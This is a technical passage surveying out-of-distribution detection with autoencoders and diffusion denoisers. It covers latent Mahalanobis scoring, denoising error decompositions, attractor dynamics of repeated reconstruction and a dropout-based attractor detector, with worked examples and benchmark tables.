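Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found real images that are unfamiliar to an autoencoder but reconstructed well. They trained a separate autoencoder on each MNIST digit and tested it against the other nine. The autoencoder trained on zeros, with a 16-number code, reconstructed some images of other digits better than at least 48% of the test zeros. Any error threshold that rejects those images also rejects about half of the test zeros.

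### Measuring distance in the latent space

Denouden and colleagues explain these cases much as the diagonal example does. The image lies near the surface that the autoencoder can reproduce, but far from the part of it that the training data occupy. The point (100, 100) has zero error, yet its code is far from every training code. They therefore add a second term to the score:

s(x) = α · √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)) + β · (reconstruction error).

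Here z is the code of x, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training codes. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z is from the mean relative to the spread of the codes in each direction. The weights α and β are each the reciprocal of their term's standard deviation on held-out familiar images, so neither term dominates. The table gives some of the resulting AUROCs.

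| Familiar digit | Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | With latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| 0 | 64 | 0.944 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 2 | 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |

The correction helps most at intermediate widths, where the code is long enough for the network to reconstruct other digits too. It makes detection worse for the digit 2 at the widest bottleneck and for the digit 5 with a two-number code. The distance also treats the training codes as a single Gaussian cloud, which is reasonable when the network is trained on one digit. If it is trained on both 0s and 1s, a blend of the two can have a code that lies between their clusters, close to the common mean, and so get a small distance. Bouman and Heskes likewise conclude that distances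 and densities in the latent space don't always reveal anomalies.

The digit 1 is an exception. Reconstruction error alone scored at least 0.998 at every width, even with a code about as long as the image. Ones are simple, so a network trained on them may never learn to reconstruct the curves of other digits.

Particle physicists call this general pattern complexity bias. According to *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026), an autoencoder trained on QCD jets, the common sprays of particles from quarks and gluons, can detect the more complex jets from top quarks, but one trained on top-quark jets struggles to detect QCD jets. Likelihood has the same asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images of house numbers are simpler.

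### The size of the input

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives two conditions for reconstruction error to be a valid score. The input's code must lie among the codes of familiar data, and the decoder must be able to reconstruct familiar data from those codes. When both hold, an unfamiliar input is reconstructed as something familiar, so the output differs from the input. If the input's code lies elsewhere, the input may be reconstructed unchanged. For example, an all-black image consists of zeros, and an autoencoder without bias terms returns zeros for it.

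Inputs close to zero also benefit. Within each linear region a ReLU autoencoder has the form r(x) = Γx + B, with a fixed matrix Γ and vector B, so

‖x − r(x)‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ · ‖x‖ + ‖B‖.

This upper bound on the error is lower for smaller inputs. This affects Zhou's detector because it reconstructs the features in a classifier's second-to-last layer instead of the image, and classifiers tend to produce smaller features for unfamiliar images. A feature vector of length 1 reconstructed as all zeros has an error of 1, while one of length 10 whose reconstruction is 20% off has an error of 2, so the failed reconstruction gets the better score. Zhou therefore divides the error by the length of the original vector, which changes the two values to 1 and 0.2.

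The effect was large in a test with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and crops from LSUN, a set of scene photographs, as the unfamiliar data. An earlier autoencoder detector that reconstructed pixels had an AUROC of 0.700. Reconstructing features instead lowered it to 0.075, an almost complete reversal of the correct ranking, and dividing by the length raised it to 0.981. The final method, which also confines the codes more tightly and reconstructs the features layer by layer, reached 0.990.

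These results depend on the classifier making very confident predictions on familiar images. To get such predictions, Zhou trained it without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. This hardly affected one architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-100 but lowered another's from 77% to 72%. Training the classifier also requires labels, so the method doesn't apply when the familiar data have none.

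### Training a model to reconstruct outliers badly

All the repairs above change the score and leave the main cause in place: ordinary training rewards good reconstruction of familiar data and does nothing to penalise it elsewhere. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, add such a penalty by turning the autoencoder into a probability model. Writing E(x) for the reconstruction error, they define a density of the form

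p(x) = e^−E(x) / Z,

where Z is the integral of e^−E(x) over all possible inputs. Training maximises the likelihood of the familiar data. Good reconstruction of a region far from the data increases Z, and this lowers the density everywhere else, including at the training images. For the linear autoencoder on an unbounded space, Z is infinite, because the error is zero along the entire subspace. The normalized autoencoder cannot have this flaw.

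Computing Z for images is impractical, but training needs only the gradient of the loss. As in other models of this kind, that is the average gradient of E over familiar images minus its average over samples from the model. Each training step therefore lowers the error on familiar images and raises it on whatever else the network currently reconstructs well. Yoon and colleagues devised a special procedure for drawing the samples needed throughout training, and they report far less reconstruction of outliers.

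Normalizing the model also has a theoretical drawback. It makes E(x) equal to −log p(x) minus a constant, so the detector ranks inputs by likelihood. Even a perfectly trained detector would then face the objections to using density, such as its dependence on the choice of coordinates.

A simpler approach, by Astrid and colleagues, adds noise to familiar samples to make artificial anomalies and trains the network to return the clean originals, so its error on the noisy versions is large by design. Bouman and Heskes point out that this work doesn't measure how much of its improvement comes from reconstructing fewer distant inputs. Gong and colleagues' memory module limits the reconstruction of distant inputs but also makes familiar reconstructions worse. The remedies are varied and partial because the causes of failure are unsettled. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026)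 still describes them as insufficiently understood.

### When unfamiliar inputs are easier to denoise

For diffusion models, one cause is clear. Their denoisers don't need a narrow code, because the added noise already destroys information, and the network has to restore it from what it knows of familiar images. The score for a clean input x at noise level σ is

s(x) = E‖x − D_P(x + σε)‖²,

averaged over the Gaussian noise ε. Here D_P is the best possible denoiser for the familiar distribution P. Javid and colleagues derive an exact expression for how much higher this score is, on average, for an unfamiliar distribution Q.

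The derivation uses a second denoiser, D_Q, the best one for Q. A detector doesn't have it, but it helps to split the error on an unfamiliar input with noisy version y:

x − D_P(y) = [x − D_Q(y)] + [D_Q(y) − D_P(y)].

After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, because D_Q(y) is by definition the average of all unfamiliar x that could have produced y. Let V_Q be the average squared error of D_Q on samples of Q, and V_P that of D_P on samples of P. Then

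average score on Q − average score on P = (V_Q − V_P) + M,

M = E‖D_Q(y) − D_P(y)‖².

The mismatch M is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser and can never be negative. By Tweedie's formula, it equals σ⁴ times the average squared difference between the two distributions' score functions at y. The term V_Q − V_P is the difference in how hard the two kinds of data are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser, and it can have either sign. Unfamiliar images get lower average errors than familiar ones when V_P − V_Q is greater than M, which means they are so much easier to denoise that even the wrong denoiser does better on them than on its own data. Better training cannot prevent this, since D_P is already ideal.

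This score fails on the same two Gaussians as likelihood. Let P be N(0, I), Q be N(0, 0.25 I), and σ = 1. In each dimension, V_P is 0.5 and V_Q is 0.2. The denoisers are D_P(y) = y/2 and D_Q(y) = y/5, so M is 0.3² × 1.25, or about 0.11. The gap is 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.11, or about −0.19. For any σ, the gap is −0.75 × (σ²/(1 + σ²))², which is always negative, so no choice of σ corrects the order. The score and −log p(x) both depend only on ‖x‖ and increase with it, so the two detectors rank inputs identically.

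To test this on real images, Javid and colleagues trained a denoiser on SVHN and used it as D_Q, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in turn as the familiar data. SVHN's house numbers were easier to denoise than CIFAR images, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the difference. The two estimated terms added up to within 8.3% of the measured gap, so using trained networks in place of ideal ones had little effect.

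Reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.148 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, and 0.122 when CIFAR-100 replaced CIFAR-10. When SVHN was the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.993 against CIFAR-10 and 0.994 against CIFAR-100. The average over all twelve dataset pairs in the benchmark was 0.704.

When the noise is very heavy, the noisy image contains almost no information about the original, so the ideal denoiser returns the average familiar image whatever the input. The score is then the squared distance from that average. House numbers have a similar average to CIFAR-10 images and a smaller variance, so they get lower scores despite being unfamiliar.

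### Two familiar points and one between them

Unfamiliar inputs can also gain an advantage by lying between clusters of familiar data. In the smallest example, familiar inputs are −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the only unfamiliar input is 0. The noise has variance s². Given a noisy value y, the odds that it came from +1 instead of −1 are e^(2y/s²), and averaging the two possibilities with these odds gives the best denoiser,

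D(y) = tanh(y/s²).

With s² = 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, twice the distance from 0 to either familiar point. A noisy value near 1 gives little information about the original input, and the denoiser returns about tanh(0.25), or 0.24. It therefore typically reconstructs the input +1 much too close to zero. It usually reconstructs the input 0 near zero too, which is correct for that input.

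With s² = 0.25, a familiar input at +1 comes back almost exactly, since tanh(4) is 0.999. The unfamiliar input 0 now has a typical noisy value of about 0.5 or −0.5, and the denoiser moves this to 0.96 or −0.96. Averaging the squared error over the noise gives these values:

| Noise variance s² | Error at ±1 (familiar) | Error at 0 (unfamiliar) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.17 | −0.62 |
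| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.64 | +0.57 |

In this decomposition, V_Q is zero because a denoiser for the unfamiliar data would always return 0 and make no error. The familiar column is therefore V_P, and the unfamiliar column is M. The ranking is reversed under heavy noise, where V_P is larger than M, but correct under light noise. In the Gaussian example, the ranking is wrong at every noise level.

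The detector also has to add noise to the input. Without noise, an input of 0 comes back as tanh(0) = 0, so its error is exactly zero for every s², while +1 comes back as tanh(1/s²), which is always slightly less than 1. Repeating the pass still leaves the 0 unchanged.

Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their setup, familiar data lie on two parallel flat sheets a distance ω apart, and unfamiliar data lie on the plane halfway between them, with the same Gaussian spread along it. Errors along the sheets are equal on average for both kinds of data, so the comparison reduces to the one-dimensional problem across the gap. Unfamiliar data have a lower average reconstruction error than familiar data when ω/σ is below some threshold, and a higher one when ω/σ is above a second, higher threshold. In the two-point example, where ω is 2, the order is wrong at a ratio of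 1 and right at a ratio of 4, and it changes at about 2.1.

The same theorem identifies the denoiser's uncertainty about the clean input as a quantity that doesn't reverse. In the two-point example, this is the variance 1 − tanh²(y/s²), which is greatest at y = 0, where both familiar points are equally likely. For s² = 0.25, it averages 0.36 for the unfamiliar input and 0.07 for familiar ones. For s² = 4, the averages are 0.83 and 0.80, still higher for the unfamiliar input, but only slightly.

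This uncertainty equals s² times the derivative of D, so a detector can estimate it by changing the noisy input slightly and measuring how much the output moves. DUO adds this kind of measurement to reconstruction error, but takes it inside the network instead of at its output.

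## What happens when an autoencoder is applied to its own output

An autoencoder's output has the same format as its input, so the network can process its own output repeatedly. Two inputs with the same reconstruction error on the first pass may follow different trajectories in later passes. Detectors that use this difference rely on dynamical systems theory, which describes where a point ends up when a map is applied to it repeatedly.

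### The iteration and its fixed points

Let E be the encoder and D the decoder. An input x has the code z(0) = E(x), and each pass decodes the current code and encodes the result:

z(t+1) = f(z(t)), where f(z) = E(D(z)).

Decoding these codes gives the images r(x), r(r(x)) and so on, so a detector can follow the trajectory in image space or latent space. The step from a code z is f(z) − z. Together, the steps from every code form a vector field on the latent space, which trajectories follow. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) points out that every autoencoder has such a field and that it can be computed without further training.

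A fixed point is a code z* with f(z*) = z*, and the autoencoder reconstructs its decoded output D(z*) perfectly. An attractor is a fixed point to which all sufficiently close starting points converge. Its basin is the set of starting points that converge to it.

The Jacobian J of f at a fixed point z* usually determines whether z* is an attractor. One pass turns a small displacement e from z* into roughly Je. If every eigenvalue of J is below 1 in absolute value, repeated passes shrink any small displacement toward zero, so z* is an attractor. If any eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, some displacements grow, and z* is not an attractor. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, call the condition for an attractor highly restrictive. Their rough guess is that a fixed point of an arbitrary map in d dimensions meets it with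 probability 1/2^d, so attractors in trained networks need an explanation.

Some autoencoders have no attractors. In the linear autoencoder with r(x) = VVᵀx, the latent map is f(z) = VᵀVz = z, so every code is a fixed point and every eigenvalue is 1. This autoencoder reproduces the distant point (100, 100) without error, so repeating the pass doesn't move the point and gives no new information. If weight decay shrinks the map slightly, say to f(z) = 0.9z, the origin attracts every code. The total distance a code travels then equals its initial distance from the origin, which would mark (100, 100) as out-of-distribution.

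A trajectory can settle into a cycle instead of a fixed point. The map f(z) = −tanh(2z), for example, has a cycle that alternates between about 0.96 and −0.96. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) notes that on a finite space, every trajectory must end in a fixed point or a cycle. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a long cycle by training a network to turn each of 389 frames of the film *Steamboat Willie* into the next. When they applied the network repeatedly, starting from random noise, it produced the film's frames in order.

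### Equal errors, different paths

In the example with familiar inputs at −1 and +1, the best denoiser for noise variance 0.5 is f(z) = tanh(2z). It has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.9575. The slope of f is 2 at 0 and about 0.166 at the outer two, so when f is applied repeatedly without adding noise, 0 repels nearby points and the outer two are attractors. The attractors lie slightly inside the familiar inputs because the denoiser's output is a weighted average of −1 and +1 that always gives some weight to both.

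| Start | Error after one pass | Total distance travelled | Passes to get within 0.00001 of the attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (familiar) | 0.036 | 0.042 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.908 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never arrives |
| 100 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 6 |

The starting points 0.9 and 0.05 have almost the same error after one pass, although 0.9 could be a slightly noisy copy of a familiar input and 0.05 lies almost midway between the two familiar points. Repeated passes take 0.05 through 0.10, 0.20, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.85 before it settles near 0.96, about 16 times as far as 0.9 travels. A detector can easily separate the two by scoring either the distance travelled or the number of passes needed to settle. Distance works better for the starting point 100, because the first pass brings it to 1 and it then converges as fast as a familiar input.

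Suppose an unfamiliar input lies at 0.95. It moves less than the familiar input at 1 and settles sooner, so it looks more familiar by both scores. Because the map is deterministic, a noisy copy of +1 that lands at 0.95 follows exactly the same path as the unfamiliar input, and no statistic of the path can separate the two. Likewise, in a real autoencoder, two images with the same code have identical latent trajectories, whatever they show.

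A point that starts at exactly 0 never moves, and one that starts very close to 0 moves away slowly. If it starts at 0.000001, its distance from 0 roughly doubles with each pass, so after ten passes it has only reached about 0.001. A detector that stops after ten passes would measure almost no movement.

### How many passes convergence takes

Let e0 be the initial distance from the attractor, and let ρ be the spectral norm of J, the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. If ρ is below 1 and the start is close enough, the distance after t passes is at most about e0·ρ^t. Setting this equal to a tolerance ε gives an estimate of the number of passes:

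T ≈ log(ε/e0) / log(ρ).

In the example, ρ is 0.166. With ε = 0.00001, the estimate for the start at 0.9 is 4.8 passes, and the trajectory takes 5. For the start at 0.05, the estimate is 6.4, but the trajectory takes 11 because it first has to leave a region where the slope is close to 2. Fumero and colleagues found a similar pattern in an autoencoder trained on MNIST with a two-number code, where the estimate had a correlation of 0.67 with the measured number of passes and was less accurate for starts far from the attractor.

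The amount of computation depends heavily on ρ. Cutting the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes 10 passes through the encoder and decoder if ρ is 0.5, but 688 if it is 0.99.

The formula also requires a stronger condition than the eigenvalue test. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues at 0.5, so its fixed point at the origin is an attractor. But the first pass moves the point (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), about twice as far from the origin, and only later passes bring it closer. A trajectory can therefore move away from an attractor at first without leaving its basin.

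### Training examples as attractors

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with 10 layers of 1,024 units to reproduce 500 ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with an error below 10⁻⁸. They then computed the eigenvalues at each photograph and found that all 500 were attractors. When they covered part of a photograph or added noise, repeated passes through the network often restored the original. Some damaged photographs ended at a different training photograph because the damage had moved them into that photograph's basin of attraction.

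They also started the iteration from 40,000 photographs the network had not seen and from 20,000 images of random noise, and found no attractors other than the training photographs. In a network like this, you can't tell from the endpoint whether the input was familiar, because new photographs and random noise both turn into training photographs.

The distance an input travels isn't a reliable sign of unfamiliarity in such networks either. Another of their networks stored 2,000 MNIST digits as attractors. One pass could leave a new digit almost unchanged, but further passes turned it into one of the training digits. Since new inputs of a familiar kind also move, a detector has to rely on unfamiliar inputs moving farther or differently.

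Exact reconstruction alone doesn't create attractors. With 100 MNIST digits, a network with one hidden layer of 512 units learned to reproduce the digits but stored none as an attractor, while a network of depth 31 with the same width stored 99. Radhakrishnan and colleagues explain the difference between fitting and storing by analysing a network with one hidden layer trained on a single example x of length 1. With suitable starting weights, training produces a map of the form

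f(z) = x · uᵀφ(v xᵀz),

where φ is the activation function and the vectors u and v hold the trained weights. Each vector has equal entries, u_i and v_i. The only nonzero eigenvalue of the Jacobian at x is v_i φ′(v_i)/φ(v_i).

With two sigmoid units and starting weights of 1, training ends at v_i ≈ 0.929, where the eigenvalue is 0.263 and x is an attractor. Choosing v_i = −2 and adjusting u_i gives a network that also reproduces x exactly, but its eigenvalue is −1.76, so nearby points move away from x. The loss on x is zero in both cases, so the attractor comes from the particular solution that training finds. This proof covers only one example. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) reports that whether attractors form with several examples depends on the length of the input vectors, which the single-example case doesn't explain.

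Memorised images can also be attractors in generative models trained on large collections. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes repeatedly adding some noise to an image and removing it with a diffusion model. Moderate noise leads to simple memorised images such as logos and web templates, and stronger noise leads to richer ones. If the noise completely erases the image, the sequence breaks, because each pass generates a new image unrelated to the last.

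Ordinary autoencoders don't fit their training data exactly, and repeated passes make even familiar images worse. Iyatomi (2026), in *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement*, measured this on six datasets, scoring the first reconstruction as 0% and the best image the decoder could be made to produce for that input as 100%. For CIFAR-10 test images, the second pass scored −143% and the fifth −917%. Successive steps went in similar directions, but the path gradually curved.

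These paths did contain information about the individual image. Iyatomi trained a second network to correct the reconstruction. On CIFAR-10 it scored 42% when its input included two steps of the path and −13% when it had only the code of the first reconstruction. Replacing the path with another image's path made the results much worse on every dataset. The code and the autoencoder's weights already determine the whole path, so the path can only make their information easier to use. Iyatomi tested each autoencoder on new images from its own dataset, so his results give no direct evidence about images from outside it.

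### The step as an estimate of the score function

Each step of the iteration also has a statistical meaning. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that the best autoencoder for removing Gaussian noise of small variance σ² satisfies

r(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇ log p(x).

The residual r(x) − x therefore estimates the score function multiplied by σ², so each pass moves the input uphill on the log-density. This is close to Tweedie's formula, which uses the density of the noisy data instead of the clean data. The same result has been proved for an autoencoder trained to reconstruct clean inputs with a penalty of σ² times the sum of the squared entries of its Jacobian. A penalty that encourages contraction is therefore enough to make the residual point uphill, at least for the ideal autoencoder.

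With this penalty, the Jacobian is approximately I + σ²H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p. Its eigenvalues are about 1 plus σ² times the curvature of the log-density. At a peak, the curvature is negative in every direction and the eigenvalues are below 1, so the peak is an attractor. At the bottom of a valley, at least one eigenvalue exceeds 1. In the two-point example, the log-density of the noisy data has curvature +2 at zero, so the slope there is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. At 0.9575, the curvature is −1.67 and the slope is 0.17.

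In Alain and Bengio's analysis, reconstruction error measures the steepness of the log-density, which is zero at the bottoms of valleys as well as at peaks. Low error therefore does not imply high density, contrary to earlier work that interpreted the error as an energy. They trained a denoising autoencoder on points along a spiral in the plane. The residual pointed to the nearest arm of the spiral, but shrank to almost nothing halfway between two arms. One pass cannot distinguish a point there from a point on the spiral, but further passes can, because they move it away from the valley and towards an arm unless it is exactly on the dividing line.

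The result assumes a flexible enough network, ideal training and very small noise. Alain and Bengio trained the spiral model several times and showed two of the most visually appealing outcomes. In another run, the noise was so weak that training provided few examples far from the spiral, and the network formed an attractor there, so an input in that region would settle where there is no data. Training with stronger noise usually removed such false attractors. The residuals of a real network also need not be the gradient of any function, so adding up the steps along a path doesn't generally recover a log-density.

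### Why training might favour contraction

Fumero and colleagues extend this account from denoising autoencoders to autoencoders in general. They argue that most trained autoencoders contract around their training data, for three reasons.

The first is initialization. They passed Gaussian noise through 12 randomly initialised image networks, and the output always had lower variance than the input. This is indirect evidence, since a map can reduce variance overall while stretching some small differences. Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues (2026) obtained a precise result in *Randomly initialized autoencoders* for ReLU autoencoders without bias terms. The random weights have variance σ²/n in a layer with n inputs. If σ² is below 1 and the network is deep and wide enough, then almost certainly the origin is the only fixed point and repeated application takes every input to it. Around one given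 input, a very deep network typically contracts for any σ² below 2. The standard initialization for ReLU networks sets σ² to 2, which is exactly the limit for this local contraction and above the limit for the global result.

Explicit regularization is the second reason. If the activation functions don't stretch distances, the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian is at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices, and weight decay lowers this product. Fumero and colleagues also count a narrow bottleneck as a contractive pressure, because a code of k numbers limits the rank of the Jacobian to k. But limiting the rank doesn't force the remaining directions to shrink. The linear autoencoder's latent map, for example, is the identity however narrow its code is.

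The third reason is training on altered inputs. A denoising autoencoder has to return the same clean image for many noisy versions of it, and a masked autoencoder has to do so for many choices of hidden patches. Both kinds of training penalise sensitivity to the alteration, but only near the training examples and only for the type of alteration used.

Accurate reconstruction works against all three. Suppose that r shrinks the distance between any two images to at most L times its original value, where L < 1. By the triangle inequality, the reconstruction errors of two images a and b then add up to at least (1 − L)‖a − b‖. If L is 0.9 and the images are 10 units apart, at least one of them has an error of 0.5 or more. A network that reconstructs varied images accurately therefore can't contract strongly everywhere. It has to preserve the differences among familiar images and contract mainly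 in other directions.

### Attractors in small autoencoders

Fumero and colleagues trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on CIFAR, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. They iterated from training images until the codes settled at attractors, then decoded each attractor and measured its cosine similarity to the nearest training image, which they call memorization. Memorization was high for codes of 2 to 16 numbers and lower for longer codes, while reconstruction error on new images fell as the code grew. With longer codes, attractors looked less like particular images and more like textures and patterns that the decoder could combine.

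This kind of memorization differs from the one Radhakrishnan and colleagues found. Their networks had more than enough capacity and fitted every training example, whereas a network with a two-number code can't represent most of its training images and outputs a few typical ones instead. In a separate test with a code of 128 numbers, Fumero and colleagues found more memorization when they trained on fewer images, which matches the earlier work.

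Cosine similarity is a loose measure of memorization. Unless the pixel values are centred first, a flat grey image has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with an image whose values lie between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A high score may therefore reflect a blurred average instead of a stored image.

To connect attractors with performance on new images, they use a bound on the reconstruction error. Let a be the attractor nearest to the code z of a new image x, and suppose that the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor K. By the triangle inequality,

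‖x − r(x)‖ ≤ ‖x − D(a)‖ + K‖z − a‖.

The first term is small if the decoded attractor resembles x, and the second is small if the attractor is close to the code of x. (Fumero and colleagues give the bound with every distance squared, which requires an extra factor of two on the right.) A few attractors that copy training images make the right-hand side small only near those images, while many well-spread attractors can make it small for new images too. The bound also applies to unfamiliar images, so one of these can get a low error by lying close to an attractor.

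They then tracked an autoencoder with a 128-dimensional code as it trained on MNIST. At first, every starting point led to the same attractor. As training went on, the number of distinct attractors reached from training and test images grew, then levelled off along with the test error. The attractors reached from Gaussian noise took longer to settle but became increasingly similar to those reached from training images.

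The paths from noise and from training data remained distinguishable. Fumero and colleagues scored each path by its average distance to the attractors of the training data, and the FPR95 for telling the two kinds of path apart fell sharply during training. This is the main evidence from their small autoencoders that a detector should score the whole path, not just its endpoint. They use the same score to detect unfamiliar photographs with a large masked autoencoder.

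However, the average includes the starting code, and a noise code may start farther away. If each pass multiplies the distance by 0.166, as happens near the attractors in the two-point example, the starting distance makes up 83% of the sum along the path. The experiment doesn't show how much of the separation comes from later passes. Gaussian noise is also easier to detect than real images of an unfamiliar kind.

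### Where the contraction argument applies

The formal theory of Fumero and colleagues assumes that f contracts on a single convex region containing all its fixed points. That assumption is too strong for the networks in their experiments. If a and b were two fixed points in the region, then

‖a − b‖ = ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖, with L < 1,

which is possible only if a = b. When f also maps the region into itself and the region is closed, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that exactly one fixed point exists and that every start in the region converges to it. Their proof uses this theorem, yet their trained autoencoders have many attractors. The theory also assumes that the codes of the data concentrate on the fixed points. With only one fixed point, all familiar images would have practically the same code.

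The assumption can still hold separately around each attractor. The slope of tanh(2z) is below 1 only where |z| is greater than about 0.44. The interval from 0.45 to 1.2 satisfies all the conditions because f maps it into itself, contracts everywhere on it, and has only one fixed point there, at 0.9575. Any interval that contains both attractors also contains 0, where the slope is 2, so f does not contract everywhere on it. The iteration that starts at 0.05 converges even though 0.05 is outside the region of contraction, so a basin can be larger than the region where the theorem applies.

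The proof also supports a weaker link to the score function than the theorem claims. Fumero and colleagues state that under contraction, the step f(z) − z is locally proportional to the score function of the codes' density. In the proof, they argue only that the step points somewhat uphill, at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the score function. They also treat the steps as small because f is contractive. But with a single fixed point z*, contraction makes the step from z at least (1 − L)‖z − z*‖ long, so steps must grow with distance from z*. The argument is plausible close to an attractor, but unfamiliar inputs may well start far from any attractor.

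Contraction near the data does not limit what a network does elsewhere. Suppose we alter the map tanh(2z) so that it returns its input unchanged beyond z = 10. The familiar inputs at ±1, even with noise of variance 0.5, practically never reach that range, so the training loss, the two attractors and the slopes around them stay the same. Under the original map, an input of 100 moves to 1 in a single pass, and its trajectory is by far the longest in the table. Under the altered map, the same input has no reconstruction error and never moves. ReLU autoencoders that extrapolate linearly beyond their training data, like those Bouman and Heskes studied, can behave similarly.

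## Detectors that score the path of repeated autoencoder reconstructions

Two detectors use repeated reconstruction differently. The older one reconstructs an input with many slightly different versions of an autoencoder and checks whether the results belong to the same class. The newer one follows a single path of repeated reconstructions and measures how far it stays from the attractors of familiar images.

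### Agreement between dropout runs

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units. It is mainly a training aid, but leaving it on at test time produces a slightly different network on each run, and the spread of the answers indicates how uncertain the network is. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout. Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues (2022), in *Autoencoder Attractors for Uncertainty Estimation*, combine it with repeated reconstruction. Their detector, the Monte Carlo attractor autoencoder, works as follows:

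1. Draw a random dropout mask, which switches off about a third of the units outside the latent layer.
2. Encode the input, decode the code, and encode the reconstruction, using the same mask throughout.
3. Pass the resulting code to a small classifier, which gives a probability for each familiar class.
4. Repeat with new masks, for 20 runs in total, and average the 20 sets of probabilities.
5. Compute the entropy of the average.

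With C classes and average probabilities p_1 to p_C, the detection score is

s(x) = −(1/log C) Σ p_c log p_c.

It is 0 when all runs give the same class with certainty and 1 when the average is spread evenly over all classes.

Because the mask is fixed within a run, each run iterates a single map with its own attractors and basins. A familiar input should move towards the same class under every mask. An unfamiliar input does not clearly belong to any one basin, so a small change to the network may send it to a different class. In an example from Dias Da Cruz and colleagues, an autoencoder trained on traffic signs turns a house number into signs of different classes.

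The entropy reflects uncertainty within each run as well as this disagreement between runs. With ten classes, the score is log 2/log 10, or 0.30, if half the runs are certain of one class and half of another. It is also 0.30 if every run gives the same two classes equal probability. If every mask turns an unfamiliar input into the same familiar class with high confidence, the score is close to 0 and the detector accepts the input.

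### Where the dropout detector won and lost

Dias Da Cruz and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 250 greyscale images per class for 25,000 epochs, so that the training images would become attractors. For ten classes, this is 62.5 million image presentations, the same number as in 1,250 epochs on the full CIFAR-10 training set. They also altered the training images with blur, noise and changes in brightness and contrast, and trained the network to return the originals. They did not check whether the training images had become attractors, because calculating the eigenvalues for each one took too much compute.

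They compared the detector with two standard ones built from ordinary classifiers. One used Monte Carlo dropout over 20 runs, and the other averaged an ensemble of ten separately trained classifiers. These classifiers had the same architecture as the encoder and were trained on the same kinds of altered images, but for 1,000 epochs. The table gives some of the AUROCs, averaged over ten repetitions. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images, and the car interiors are computer-generated pictures of back seats.

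| Familiar set | Unfamiliar set | Attractor autoencoder | Same, without recursion | Dropout classifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.745 | 0.615 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 0.922 | 0.872 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.916 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.775 | 0.560 | 0.749 | 0.776 |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 0.914 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.763 |
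| Car interiors | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Car interiors | GTSRB | 0.958 | 0.705 | 0.699 | 0.747 |

The attractor autoencoder did much better than both alternatives on traffic signs and car interiors, but with MNIST as the familiar set it did worse than both on every unfamiliar set. Its worst result with MNIST was against Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, where it scored 0.644 and the dropout classifier scored 0.934. At the threshold that accepts 95% of digits, it accepted 99.4% of the Omniglot characters. A plausible reason is that these characters consist of strokes much like those in digits, so the network can turn a character into the same digit under every mask.

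The results were closer on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, where the attractor autoencoder usually beat the dropout classifier but seldom beat the ensemble. Dias Da Cruz and colleagues suggest that their method suits visually complex images, and leave the explanation to future work. The gap was wider on traffic signs and car interiors partly because the other methods scored much lower there. All the networks were trained on a few thousand images at most, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would fare against classifiers trained on full datasets.

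The detector was also worse than the dropout classifier, on all five familiar sets, at giving high scores to misclassified test images from those sets. On MNIST, the detector's AUROC was 0.799 and the dropout classifier's was 0.901.

### How much of this is due to recursion?

The column without recursion comes from an ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure its contribution. Recursion raised the AUROC on 20 of the 21 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. For car interiors, the version without recursion scored within about 0.03 of the dropout classifier on all five unfamiliar image collections, so recursion accounts for almost all of the detector's advantage over dropout there.

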